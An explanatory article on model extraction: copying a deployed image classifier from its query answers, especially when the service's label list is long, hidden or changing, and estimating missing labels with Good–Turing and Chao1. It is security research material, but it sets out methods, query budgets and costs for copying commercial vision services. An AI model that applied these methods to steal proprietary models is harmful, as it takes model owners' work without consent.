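# Copying an image classifier whose list of classes is very long or unknown

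## What it means to copy a model through its interface

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means training a copy of someone else's machine-learning model, the target model, on the answers it gives to queries. The owner keeps the target model on a server, and customers send it inputs through an interface and get predictions back, often for a small fee. The owner does not share the parameters (the numbers set by training) or the training data. But every answer is a sample of the function that the target model computes, and an outsider with enough samples can fit a copy to them.

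People copy a model for two reasons, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the product without paying for the data, expertise and training runs behind it. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a stand-in to study in private, for example to look for altered images that will also fool the target, or to work out whether a particular photograph was in the target's training data.

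### What a classifier returns

An image classifier sorts pictures into K classes. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the K logits into K positive scores that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest score is the prediction. The owner decides how much of this output the customer sees. Suppose the picture shows a beagle, and the scores are 0.80 for beagle, 0.15 for foxhound and 0.03 for basset hound, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the other classes. An interface that returns full scores gives the customer all K numbers. A top-k output with k = 2 contains only beagle at 0.80 and foxhound at 0.15. A hard label is just the word "beagle". Jagielski and colleagues list two more levels of output, the top label with its score and the raw logits, and expect an attacker to do better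 when each answer contains more information.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, a paper on a defence against copying, trace the advantage of full scores to the losing classes. The 0.15 for foxhound gives the copy information about how beagles look that the label alone does not. The paper's measurements suggest, though, that there may be little of this information to collect. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the target gave its top class more than 0.99999 on the median image, so an interface that rounded to three decimals would effectively return a hard label at least half the time. A longer list of classes does not by itself make the scores more informative. The losing classes together received about 0.006 on the median image of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only 0.0004 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute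 the difference to the strength of the Tiny-ImageNet target, which started from a pretrained network.

### The extraction loop

To copy a model, an attacker collects inputs, sends them to the target, stores each input with its answer, and trains the copy on these pairs as if the answers were labels from a human annotator. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send. Some attackers use the whole budget at once, while others use part of it to train a first copy, use that copy to pick the next batch of inputs, and repeat.

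Jagielski and colleagues simulated the one-pass version at large scale. Their target had 193 million parameters and had been trained on a billion Instagram images. It picked the right class for 84.2% of test images on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. The attackers took a tenth of ImageNet's public training images, about 130,000, and queried the target for labels instead of using the human ones. The larger of their two copies had the true class among its five best guesses for 84.8% of test images, against 83.5% when they trained the same network on the human labels. The gain is small, but the comparison is demanding because the attackers could have used the human labels without querying the target.

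### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how often a model gives the true label. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, writing $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for the top label of the target and of the copy,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat g(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat g(x_i) = \hat f(x_i)],$$

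where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Take ten pictures of cats and dogs and a mediocre target that gets six of them right. Three possible copies come out as follows.

| | True label | Target | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1–4 | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| Images 5–6 | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Images 7–8 | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat |
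| Images 9–10 | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Accuracy | | 6/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Fidelity | | | 10/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Copy A reproduces every mistake the target makes, so it is perfect for reconnaissance. A thief would prefer copy B, which is a better classifier but a less faithful replica. Copy C has exactly the target's accuracy but agrees with it on only two images out of ten. For this reason, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) warn in their survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, that equal accuracy can be a coincidence. Accuracy and fidelity do constrain each other, because a copy can be more or less accurate than the target only on images where the two disagree. At 95% fidelity, their accuracies therefore differ by at most five percentage points. Fidelity also has a practical advantage for the attacker, who can measure it without knowing any true labels.

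This kind of attack probably can't achieve perfect fidelity, however many queries the attacker sends. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy on the target's exact training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of ten kinds of clothing, and the two models agreed on 93.4% of the test set. Agreement rose only to 93.7% when they also fixed the random starting values and the order of the training images, because small chance differences in training still decided the remaining cases.

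High average fidelity also does not determine how a copy will label any one input. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied models that predict facts such as income from US census records. They then made 5,000 variants of each copy by switching off a few of its units at random. Under one of their two attacks, fidelity stayed above 91% on every task. Yet on the income task, with only a few units off, between 20% and 74% of people received a different label from at least one variant than from the baseline model. This range sounds worse than it is, because a person is counted even if only one of the 5,000 variants disagrees with the baseline. A more robust measure is the disagreement of the most deviant variant, which differed from the baseline on 8 to 10% of people. All the variants came from one copy, so the experiment does not show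 how much separately stolen copies of the same model would differ.

### The usual setting

Put formally, the target is a function $f$ that maps an image to a vector of K scores, one for each of K known classes. The attacker chooses images $x_1, \dots, x_B$, where $B$ is the query budget, and receives $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_B)$. The copy $g_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and produces K scores of its own. Training looks for the parameters that minimise its average disagreement with the target on the queried images:

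$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,g_\theta(x_i)\big), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the copy's scores equal the target's and grows as they move apart. With a hard label $y$, the vector $p$ is 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the sum reduces to $-\log q_y$. Minimizing this raises the copy's score for that class.

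The attacker in Ullah and Khojasteh fits this description closely and also has unlabelled images from the same distribution as the target's training data. Other attackers have less. The attacker in *ES Attack (2020)* has no images related to the target's training set, but the service in the paper's problem statement still returns the probabilities of K classes.

### From solving equations to training on answers

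The earliest attack of this kind dates from 2005, when Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek recovered the weights of simple two-class models from their labels. Most of the literature follows Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who noticed that the scores commercial services returned made the job much easier. Logistic regression, one of the commonest two-class models, computes its score from $d$ input features as $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. Undo the outer function and what remains is

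$$w \cdot x + \beta = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, namely the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$. So $d+1$ suitable queries give the exact model. On their test sets that took 41 queries on average. They also tried it on Amazon's machine-learning service, against models they had trained in their own accounts, and copied a ten-class digit recogniser with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy matched the target on every input they tested.

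A model of this type with $c$ classes has $c(d+1)$ unknowns, but each answer with full scores gives $c$ equations, so the number of queries needed is roughly independent of the number of classes. Hard labels give no such equations, so when Tramèr and colleagues restricted themselves to labels, they trained a new model on the answers instead. For two-class linear models, their best version of this method needed 827 queries on average to agree with the target on more than 99% of inputs, about twenty times as many as solving the equations took. For other models, it needed up to a hundred times as many.

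Training a copy on the target's answers was the slower method in 2016, but it scaled to larger models. The neural network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had 2,225 parameters. According to the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter. At that rate, the 193-million-parameter ImageNet target would need hundreds of millions of queries, even if the method worked on such a deep network. Later attacks on image classifiers, including Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, therefore trained neural networks to imitate the target's behaviour instead of recovering its parameters.

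### Comparing one attack with another

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and finds that few of their results can be compared fairly. As a remedy, it proposes a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

The attacker's knowledge matters most. The attacker may have images from the target's training distribution, other images from its problem domain (the kinds of input it was built to classify), images from outside that domain, or no real images at all. The target may return labels, scores, or explanations that mark the image regions behind a prediction. The copy may or may not share the target's architecture. These four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and two architecture cases make 24 scenarios. The review also recommends that researchers report whether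 the copy started from a pretrained network, since pretraining can help a lot and most papers leave it out. The query budget determines what the attacker can do. The attacker's goal is accuracy, fidelity, or transferability, which is the rate at which altered images that fool the copy also fool the target.

Oliynyk and colleagues advise comparing only attacks that fall in the same scenario. No scenario contains more than 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter contain none. Within a scenario, researchers should use the same test images and report accuracy, fidelity and the number of queries. They should also report the target's own accuracy, because a copy that is right 70% of the time is close to a target at 72% but far behind one at 95%. The review also distinguishes an attacker's budget from the number of queries an attack needs before the copy stops improving, which many papers treat as the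 same.

The same review shows how narrow the evidence is. Of the 47 papers, 45 attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing or CIFAR-10 images, all with ten classes, and only eight tried CIFAR-100. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend tests on real services, but acknowledge that evaluators can't see the details they need, that the services may change without notice, and that such tests raise ethical problems. Their threat model has no category for services that return scores for only a few classes, and it omits the attacker's knowledge of the class list.

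Nearly all of this work rests on three assumptions, none of which holds for a general vision service. One is that K is known. The attacker has to decide how many outputs the copy should have, and what each stands for, before training it. Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who lacks the list of classes, but thought that queries would generally reveal it and left the matter to future work. Queries would surely reveal a list of ten classes, but it is much less obvious that they would reveal a list of many thousands.

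Another assumption is that every class can be sampled, meaning that the target assigns each label to enough of the attacker's images for the copy to learn it. An attacker who draws images from the target's training distribution can achieve this with almost no extra effort, but one who does not know what the target classifies cannot be sure of it. If the target returns only hard labels, its answers contain no information about a class that no image triggers.

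The last assumption is that the target returns its whole score vector. Breaking this assumption alone may do little harm to the copy. When Jagielski and colleagues cut the ImageNet target's answers from 1,000 scores to the top five, the larger copy trained on a tenth of the images reached 85.0% on the five-guess measure, slightly above the 84.8% it had reached with all 1,000 scores. But that attacker knew the 1,000 classes in advance and had images of every one.

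## When the list of classes is long, hidden or open-ended

The ImageNet target of Jagielski and colleagues was convenient to copy, even with truncated answers. A general-purpose vision service, such as one a company might use to tag its photo archive, can differ from it in five ways. The list of labels may be long, the owner may keep it secret, and it may change while the attacker is still collecting answers. The answers may leave out most of the scores, and several labels may be correct for the same image. These properties often occur together, so it is easy to blame the wrong one for a poor copy. But none of them implies another, and each interferes with a different part of the extraction loop.

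### Five separate properties

The copy needs examples of every class, so the number of inputs and queries has to grow with K. ImageNet presents only this difficulty, since its list of classes is long but public and fixed, each test image has one official label, and a researcher can set up a target that returns every score. The attack in Jagielski and colleagues used about 130 images per class. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take 1.3 million queries. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a record of how commercial prediction services answered the same inputs between 2020 and 2022, lists a price of $15 per 10,000 queries for Google's image tagging, so those 1.3 million queries would cost about $2,000.

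Money is probably a smaller problem than finding enough images for every label, because some labels are much rarer than others. If a label applies to a fraction $q$ of the attacker's pictures, $B$ queries yield about $Bq$ examples of it. For a label that fits one picture in 100,000, 1.3 million queries yield about 13 examples, a tenth of what the ImageNet attackers had per class.

An unpublished list of classes, even a short one, makes the copy harder to build because its last layer needs one output per class. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers train their own image classifiers with between 2 and 250 labels per dataset. Suppose a factory trains one to recognise twelve kinds of defect and lets outsiders query it without telling them what the twelve are. An attacker can add an output whenever a new label turns up, but the copy can never return the labels that don't, and the attacker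 can't tell whether any are left. Measuring the copy's fidelity may not reveal the gap either. If the test images come from the same pool as the queries, a label that never appeared in the answers will be almost absent from the test too, so the measured fidelity will be too high.

Truncation removes some of the scores that the copy should learn to match. Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class models without using any scores, but they knew both classes and could sample both, so missing scores were their only difficulty of this kind. A missing score may be close to zero, but it is not zero. In the earlier beagle example, an attacker who sees only the top two scores still knows that the other classes share the remaining 0.05.

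This reasoning fails when an image can have several correct labels. COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, has a short and known list of 80 object categories, but one photograph can contain a dog, a car and a person. Softmax makes the classes compete for a total of one, which is wrong for such pictures. The usual alternative scores each label by itself, as logistic regression does, with $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$. Each $p_k$ lies between 0 and 1, but their sum can be anything up to K. If an answer shows the two best labels at 0.80 and 0.75, a third label might still have 0.74. The training objective has to change as well, since the target's answer is no longer a single probability distribution. A common choice treats every label as its own yes-or-no question and adds up the errors:

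$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p_k \log q_k + (1-p_k)\log(1-q_k)\big]$$

Here $q_k$ is the copy's score for label $k$. The second term penalises the copy for labels that the target rejects, so the attacker needs to know which labels those are. Fidelity needs a new definition too, because comparing one top label with another ignores the rest of the answer. For the accuracy of image tagging, Chen and colleagues divide the number of labels that two sets share by the number that appear in either set:

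$$\frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

They use the formula to compare a service's labels with the true ones, but it can also compare a copy's labels with its target's. If the target returns dog, grass and ball, and the copy returns dog, grass and tree, they share two of the four distinct labels, so the score is 0.5.

A changing list of classes undermines the assumption that there is a single function to copy. For example, a service might publish the seven facial expressions it recognises and give each face one of them, with full scores. If its owner adds an eighth halfway through the attack, the earlier answers contain no examples of it, and some of them may now be wrong. The answers can also change while the list stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested Microsoft's facial-expression service on a benchmark with seven emotions and found that about 3% of its answers differed between measurements,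 although its accuracy hardly changed.

### What commercial services return

Google Cloud Vision, Google's general image-analysis service, labels objects, places, activities and much else. According to Google's documentation, each label has an English description, a score from 0 to 1, and a topicality value for how relevant the label is to the whole image. Some labels also have an identifier from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things. The service returns up to ten labels per image unless the customer asks for a different number.

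Google's example image shows a street at night. The service returns street at 0.873, snapshot at 0.852, town at 0.848, night at 0.804 and alley at 0.713. These scores add up to 4.09, so they can't be softmax scores. The topicality value equals the score for all five labels, so in this example the extra field gives an attacker no new information.

Google gives no complete list of labels in this documentation. Firebase's *Image Labeling* page, written for app developers who use the same service, puts the number at more than 10,000 and gives 60 examples, three for each of 20 categories. The page also shows why the identifiers matter. A picture of a stadium gets both "football player" and "soccer player", with different identifiers. A reader in Europe would take these for synonyms, but Google counts them as separate entities, so a copy that merged them would have one class too few. Google does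 publish a numbered list of labels for the default model in ML Kit, its toolkit for mobile apps, but that list has only a little over 400 labels.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) looked for altered images that fool a classifier. They did not train a copy, but they had to work out what the cloud service's interface reveals. They put the number of classes at several thousand, with no published list. Each answer contained at most ten labels, and the number of labels varied from image to image without a stated rule. The scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits.

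The uncertainty about the scores would also rule out equation solving, which works only if the attacker knows the function that produced them. If the function is unknown, a score of 0.87 still ranks a label above one with 0.80, but the attacker can't recover the logit behind it. Because the results vary in length, the attacker also can't tell why a label is missing. It might have come eleventh, or it might have fallen below an unknown cut-off. The number of classes may not have grown from "several thousand" in 2018 to Firebase's 10,000, since Ilyas and colleagues had no list to count from.

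Amazon's equivalent, Rekognition, leaves out labels with a confidence below 55% unless the customer changes the threshold, and it can return up to 1,000 labels, according to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page. If a response with the default settings contains fewer than 1,000 labels, any missing label therefore has a confidence below 55%. This bound is weak, but it gives customers more information about missing labels than Google's documented default of ten labels does.

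Rekognition also arranges its labels in a hierarchy. A picture of a car gets the label Car together with its parent, Vehicle, and its grandparent, Transportation. In another AWS example, a photograph of a tulip gets the labels flower, plant and tulip, each with a confidence of 99.0562%. The identical values suggest that the service may copy one score up the hierarchy instead of computing three. If so, the three labels contain less information than they seem to. An attacker who knew the hierarchy could also fill in the parent labels without having to learn them. But such ties make a hard label difficult to define, because no single label has the highest score.

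Amazon used to share its list of classes only case by case, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, its support forum, that probably dates from around 2021. AWS (2021) announced on 16 July that customers could download the complete list. The announcement gives the list's length only as "thousands", and a later answer on AWS re:Post links to version 3.0 of the file. Publishing the list did not require a different model, so the owner decides whether a list is hidden.

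Microsoft's Azure can label the same image with both categories and tags. Microsoft's *Image categorization* page lists all 86 categories in their hierarchy and contrasts them with the "thousands of tags" that the service can also return. According to *Image tagging (version 4.0)*, the tags have no hierarchy and cover the setting and furniture of a scene as well as its main subject. No complete list of tags seems to be public, so an attacker who knew every category in advance would still have to discover the tags one by one.

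Clarifai is a smaller company that specialises in image recognition. According to its *Prediction Parameters* page, its general model has over 11,000 concepts, Clarifai's word for labels, and customers can retrieve all of them through the interface. According to its notes on one version of the model, *general-image-recognition-vit*, Clarifai trained and tested it on 20 million images with about 10,000 concepts, several per image. Clarifai describes the class distribution as long-tailed, meaning that a few concepts are very common and many are rare. The average of at least 2,000 images per concept is therefore a poor guide to how many a typical concept has. If customers' pictures follow a similar distribution, an attacker who samples them at random will see the common concepts repeatedly and miss many of the rare ones.

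| Set of labels | Stated length | Complete list public? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | more than 10,000 | none in the documentation |
| Google ML Kit, default model | more than 400 | yes |
| Amazon Rekognition | thousands | yes, since July 2021 |
| Azure tags | thousands | apparently not |
| Azure categories | 86 | yes |
| Clarifai general model | more than 11,000 | yes, through the interface |

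The companies reported the lengths in the table, and they may not all have counted the same thing. For example, Amazon moved some names into a separate field for synonyms, so its total depends on whether synonyms are included.

### How much the answers change

The most detailed early measurement comes from Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues' *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019). They sent the same photographs to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services over eleven months between April 2018 and March 2019, with a gap in the autumn. Their two larger sets contained 1,650 personal photographs and 5,000 images from COCO, and they repeated the queries about every eight days. They call the services A, B and C without revealing which is which.

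Most answers were stable, except those from Service A, which changed its top label at some point for 16.19% of the personal photographs and 5.85% of the COCO images. Where the top label stayed the same, the confidence values moved by less than one part in 10,000, which Cummaudo and colleagues attributed to noise. An attacker who collected all the answers within a week would probably have noticed no changes, but one who spread the queries over several months would have trained on some contradictory answers.

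Two of the three services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study. A program that compares text exactly will treat "Dog" and "dog" as two classes, so a count of distinct labels can rise even if nothing has been added to the model's vocabulary. Cummaudo and colleagues converted all the labels to lower case, and an attacker could do the same.

The study also gives an idea of how often an image has several correct labels. Service C returned more than one label with the highest score for 57% of the personal photographs and 82% of the COCO images. One picture of a hot chocolate got seven labels, from "hot chocolate" to "food", each with a score of 98.49%. For this service, hard labels and top-label fidelity would be poorly defined on most images.

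Borrowing a competitor's published list in place of a hidden one seems unlikely to work well. The three services that Cummaudo and colleagues compared all agreed on a top label for only 2.7% of the personal photographs and 4.7% of the COCO images. The comparison exaggerates the differences, because it counted "car" and "automobile" as a disagreement, as well as "dog" and "animal". But a borrowed list would need exactly the right words and the right level of detail, and these results suggest that it would often have neither.

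Chen and colleagues found larger changes over a longer period when they compared the image tagging of Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Everypixel, in October 2020 and February 2022. On COCO, fewer than 30% of Everypixel's answers stayed the same, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Microsoft's accuracy rose by about ten points and Google's by one. Answers can change more than accuracy does, because an update may fix some mistakes and introduce others.

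The Everypixel figure may count small changes as full ones. For single labels, Chen and colleagues count an answer as unchanged only if it is identical at both dates. If they applied the same rule to sets of labels, an answer that lost one label out of five would count as changed. The three benchmarks also have only 20, 25 and 80 labels, so the measurement misses changes among the thousands of other labels in each service's vocabulary. This is good evidence that a vision service can change substantially in sixteen months, but weak evidence of how much a typical service does. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of image tagging since, so the rate of change in current services is unknown.

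The companies' own announcements partly show how their lists have changed. Clarifai (2017) said its general model had nearly 10,000 concepts, and it now has more than 11,000. Lei Zhang, a research manager at Microsoft, co-wrote an undated post reporting that the company's vision service had more than doubled the types of things it could recognise in an image. In the most specific announcement, *Amazon Rekognition Labels adds 600 new labels*, AWS reported adding more than 600 labels, including landmarks, sports and kinds of damage to cars and houses. It also improved accuracy on more than 2,000 existing labels, so the list must have had at least 2,600 entries afterwards.

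The same update removed some labels from the main part of the answer. Rekognition used to return both Mobile Phone and Cell Phone for a picture of a phone. After the update it returned Mobile Phone, with Cell Phone in a separate field for aliases.

An attack that straddles such an update produces a blend of both versions. Suppose the target gives a certain kind of picture the scores $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it, and a share $\alpha$ of the collected answers comes from before. Under either of the training objectives above, the copy with the lowest average error returns

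$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)p'.$$

If 30% of the phone pictures went through the old version, and the attacker treats a missing label as a score of zero, the copy will learn to give Cell Phone a score of about 0.3. This matches neither version, because the old one would have scored it near 1 and the new one no longer has it in the main list. Rekognition returns its model's version number with each answer, so an attacker can separate the old version's answers from the new one's. Google's documented sample response has no version field.

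### Hidden lists and open label spaces

The list of classes behind these services is finite at any given time, even if it is long and secret, so reconstructing it is at least a well-defined task. An attacker who kept sending new images would see more and more of the list. This approach doesn't carry over to an open label space, which has no fixed list of classes.

One kind of open label space arises when the user supplies the labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, works this way. It converts an image $x$ into a vector $u(x)$ and a piece of text $t$ into a vector $v(t)$, and measures how well they match by the angle between the two:

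$$s(x,t) = \frac{u(x)\cdot v(t)}{\|u(x)\|\,\|v(t)\|}$$

To classify a picture, the user writes down some candidate labels, and a softmax turns the values of $s$ into scores. The scores depend on the candidates. A picture of a beagle might get 0.99 for "dog" if the only alternative is "car", but much less if the alternatives are "beagle" and "hound". The user chooses K, so it can't be hidden from the attacker. The attacker has to copy a function of an image and a text, and choose both for every query.

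Some fixed lists look open to the customer. Rekognition and Clarifai both let customers name the labels they want to see, but customers are selecting from an existing list. Rekognition accepts only exact names from its list, and Clarifai's interface returns an error if none of the requested names are on the model's list. The factory's defect model from earlier is another borderline case. Its owner chose the labels freely, but did so before training, so anyone who queries the finished model faces a fixed list of twelve.

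The other kind of open label space arises when the model answers in free text. Among the services above, Azure comes closest to this, since it can return a description of the image in full sentences alongside its tags. Microsoft's *Image tagging* page calls the tags the foundation for this description, so the description may contain little more information than the tags do. A model that composes its answers freely has no such limit. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ possible sequences of ten words. Even if only a tiny fraction make sense, no attacker can give each one its own output, so the copy has to generate text as well. Exact agreement also stops being a useful measure of fidelity, since "a dog on a beach" and "a beach with a dog on it" describe the same picture but count as different answers.

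## Finding out which labels exist

If a service has a finite but hidden list of labels, an attacker has to reconstruct the list from the service's answers. The copy will lack any label that never appears in those answers, a limitation that also applies to Copycat CNN. Ecologists have the same problem when they want to know how many species live on an island but have seen only the ones they trapped.

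### Equally common labels

Suppose that all K labels are equally likely and that each answer contains exactly one of them. Once the attacker has seen $i$ labels, the next answer is new with probability $(K-i)/K$, so the average wait for a new label is $K/(K-i)$ queries. Adding up the waits from the first label to the last gives

$$K\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K}\right) \approx K(\ln K + 0.577).$$

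For K = 10,000, this is 10,000 × (9.210 + 0.577), or about 98,000 queries. Finding the first 5,000 labels takes only about 6,900 queries, while finding the last 100 takes about 52,000, so an attacker who settles for 99% of the labels needs less than half as many queries.

### Rare labels

Real labels are not equally common, since far more photographs show a person than a ginger beer. A simple model makes the frequency of a label proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common label appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on:

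$$p_r = \frac{1}{r\,H_K}, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K}.$$

For K = 10,000, $H_K$ is about 9.79. The most common label makes up about 10% of the answers, and the rarest about one in 98,000. (This is the same number as before because both are $K H_K$.)

A label with frequency $p_r$ is absent from all $n$ answers with probability $(1-p_r)^n$. The expected number of unseen labels is the sum of these probabilities:

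$$U(n) = \sum_{r=1}^{K}(1-p_r)^n \approx \int_0^K e^{-n/(rH_K)}\,dr$$

After 100,000 queries, the label at rank 1,000 has almost certainly appeared. The label at rank 5,000 is still missing with probability 0.13, and the rarest label, at rank 10,000, with probability 0.36. The expected number of unseen labels is about 1,400. After 400,000 queries, the rarest label is missing with probability 0.017, and the expected number of unseen labels falls to about 30. Reducing it to one takes roughly 690,000 queries.

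These numbers are very sensitive to how steeply the frequencies fall. The same calculation with $p_r$ proportional to $1/r^{1.2}$ or $1/r^{1.5}$ gives much worse results for the attacker:

| Frequencies of the 10,000 labels | Rarest label | Unseen after 100,000 queries | Unseen after 400,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 | practically 0 |
| 1/rank | 1 in 98,000 | 1,400 | 30 |
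| 1/rank^1.2 | 1 in 300,000 | 4,000 | 820 |
| 1/rank^1.5 | 1 in 2.6 million | 7,700 | 5,300 |

To predict how many labels they will find within a given budget, the attacker would need to know how common the rare labels are, but most of those have not turned up yet.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage worldwide, collected Google Cloud Vision's labels for about 543 million news images from 2015 to 2019. It found 16,528 distinct labels, with an average of about eight per image. The most common label, "person", was on 14% of the images, and the tenth, "car", was on 5%. The tenth label was therefore more than a third as common as the first, while the 1/rank model predicts a tenth. The frequencies fall more slowly than 1/rank across the top ten, but we can't infer from this how they fall at the bottom of the list, where the unseen labels are.

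The total of 16,528 includes any labels that Google dropped or renamed during those years and leaves out any that no news picture triggered, so it isn't the length of Google's list either.

Discovery is faster than the table suggests because each image returns eight labels. If the 1/rank model describes each label's share of all the labels returned, a label with share $p_r$ appears on an image with probability $8p_r$. About 50,000 images are then equivalent to 400,000 single-label answers. This holds even if some labels usually appear together, such as "car" and "vehicle", because $U(n)$ adds up each label's own chance of being absent. It could fail if the number of labels per answer is limited and rare labels tend to fall just below the cutoff.

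### Estimating what is still missing

All of this assumes that the attacker knows K. Without K, the best evidence about the missing labels comes from labels that have appeared only once or twice. Common labels contain almost no information about the missing ones because they would be in the sample anyway. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains this for species.

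The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, gives the probability that the next answer will contain a new label. If $f_1$ is the number of labels that have appeared exactly once in $n$ answers, the estimate is $f_1/n$. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives it in a few lines. The $n$-th answer is new if it contains some label $r$ that none of the previous $n-1$ answers contained, which has probability

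$$\sum_r p_r(1-p_r)^{n-1}.$$

The expected number of labels that appear exactly once in $n$ answers is $n$ times this sum, because the single appearance could come at any of the $n$ positions, so $f_1/n$ estimates the sum.

For example, suppose 1,000 answers contain 200 distinct labels, 60 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next answer is a new label is about 60/1,000, or 6%. The 200 known labels therefore account for about 94% of future answers, though possibly for a much smaller share of the classifier's full list. The estimate assumes that the answers are independent random draws and that neither the list nor the source of images changes. It does not assume any particular distribution of label frequencies.

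The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, puts a number on the missing labels themselves. With $f_2$ for the number of labels seen exactly twice, it is

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short argument for the formula. If every label had the same expected count $\lambda$, the numbers of labels seen zero times, once and twice would be in the proportions $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. Then $f_1/f_0$ is $\lambda$ and $f_2/f_1$ is $\lambda/2$, and eliminating $\lambda$ leaves the formula. In the example it gives 60²/(2 × 30) = 60 missing labels, and so a list of at least 260. (If no label has appeared exactly twice, statisticians use $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ instead.)

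The formula gives a minimum because labels differ in frequency, which makes the true number of labels higher on average than the estimate. *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* describes the result as a minimum for the same reason. A minimum can still be useful. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the formula to French and Dutch medieval literature, treats a reliable lower bound as better than an inaccurate best guess.

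How far below the truth the minimum lies depends on the frequencies. Here are the values to expect after 100,000 single-label answers under two of the models above, each with 10,000 labels:

| | 1/rank | 1/rank^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels seen | 8,560 | 2,290 |
| Seen exactly once | 2,160 | 1,275 |
| Seen exactly twice | 1,840 | 336 |
| Chance that the next answer is new | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Missing, according to Chao1 | 1,270 | 2,420 |
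| Actually missing | 1,440 | 7,710 |

Chao1 comes close in the first case but misses more than two-thirds of the unseen labels in the second. The Good–Turing estimate is easy to misread in the second case because new labels turn up less often than in the first, although five times as many are missing. An attacker who stopped because only one answer in 80 contained a new label would have less than a quarter of the list.

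Schmitz and Rahmann found the same weakness when they compared about twenty methods. They simulated populations of 100,000 individuals from 10,000 species, with nine patterns of species frequencies, and drew samples of 1% to 90%. Chao1 was among the more accurate methods that don't require the population size. But when frequencies fell roughly as 1/rank, it tended to underestimate the number of species, severely so if the sample was small.

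Methods that only predict what a larger sample would contain did better. One of them, PreSeq, was among the best for these patterns and could make predictions for samples about ten times as large. Such predictions may also be more useful to an attacker, who has to decide whether another batch of queries is worth the money. The simulations drew from a finite pool with an average of ten individuals per species, so the error sizes may not apply to an almost unlimited supply of web images.

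Vision services can also give one image several labels, which doesn't fit the comparison because Schmitz and Rahmann restricted it to individuals that belong to a single species. An image with eight labels is more like a trap containing eight species. The formulas still work if the attacker counts images instead of individual labels. The attacker can then estimate how many new labels the next image will bring by dividing the number of labels that appeared on exactly one image by the number of images.

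False rarities also inflate both estimates. In microbiology, for example, a misread DNA sequence can look like a new species that occurs only once. With a vision service, changes in capitalisation and updates during the collection have the same effect. Misclassifications don't, because if the service labels a horse "zebra", "zebra" is still on its list.

### A measurement on Google's service

Nyckel, a company that sells custom image classifiers, tried to reconstruct Google's list in 2023 (Mathew, 2023, *Google Cloud Vision API Class List*). It sent Google random images from LAION-400M, a large collection of links to pictures on the public web, and recorded every label returned. It stopped after more than 400,000 images, which cost several hundred dollars. New labels were still appearing by then, though more slowly, so further images would have revealed more.

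The measurement shows that a small company can collect a large part of a hidden vocabulary cheaply, and suggests that the 1/rank model with 10,000 labels is too optimistic. Under that model, even with one label per image, the last 100,000 images would have added only about 70 labels, and the curve would have looked flat. With several labels per image, it would have flattened much earlier. Either Google's rare labels are rarer than in the model, or the list is much longer than 10,000, or both. The first explanation seems more likely, because even a list of 20,000 would not keep the curve rising if each image had eight labels.

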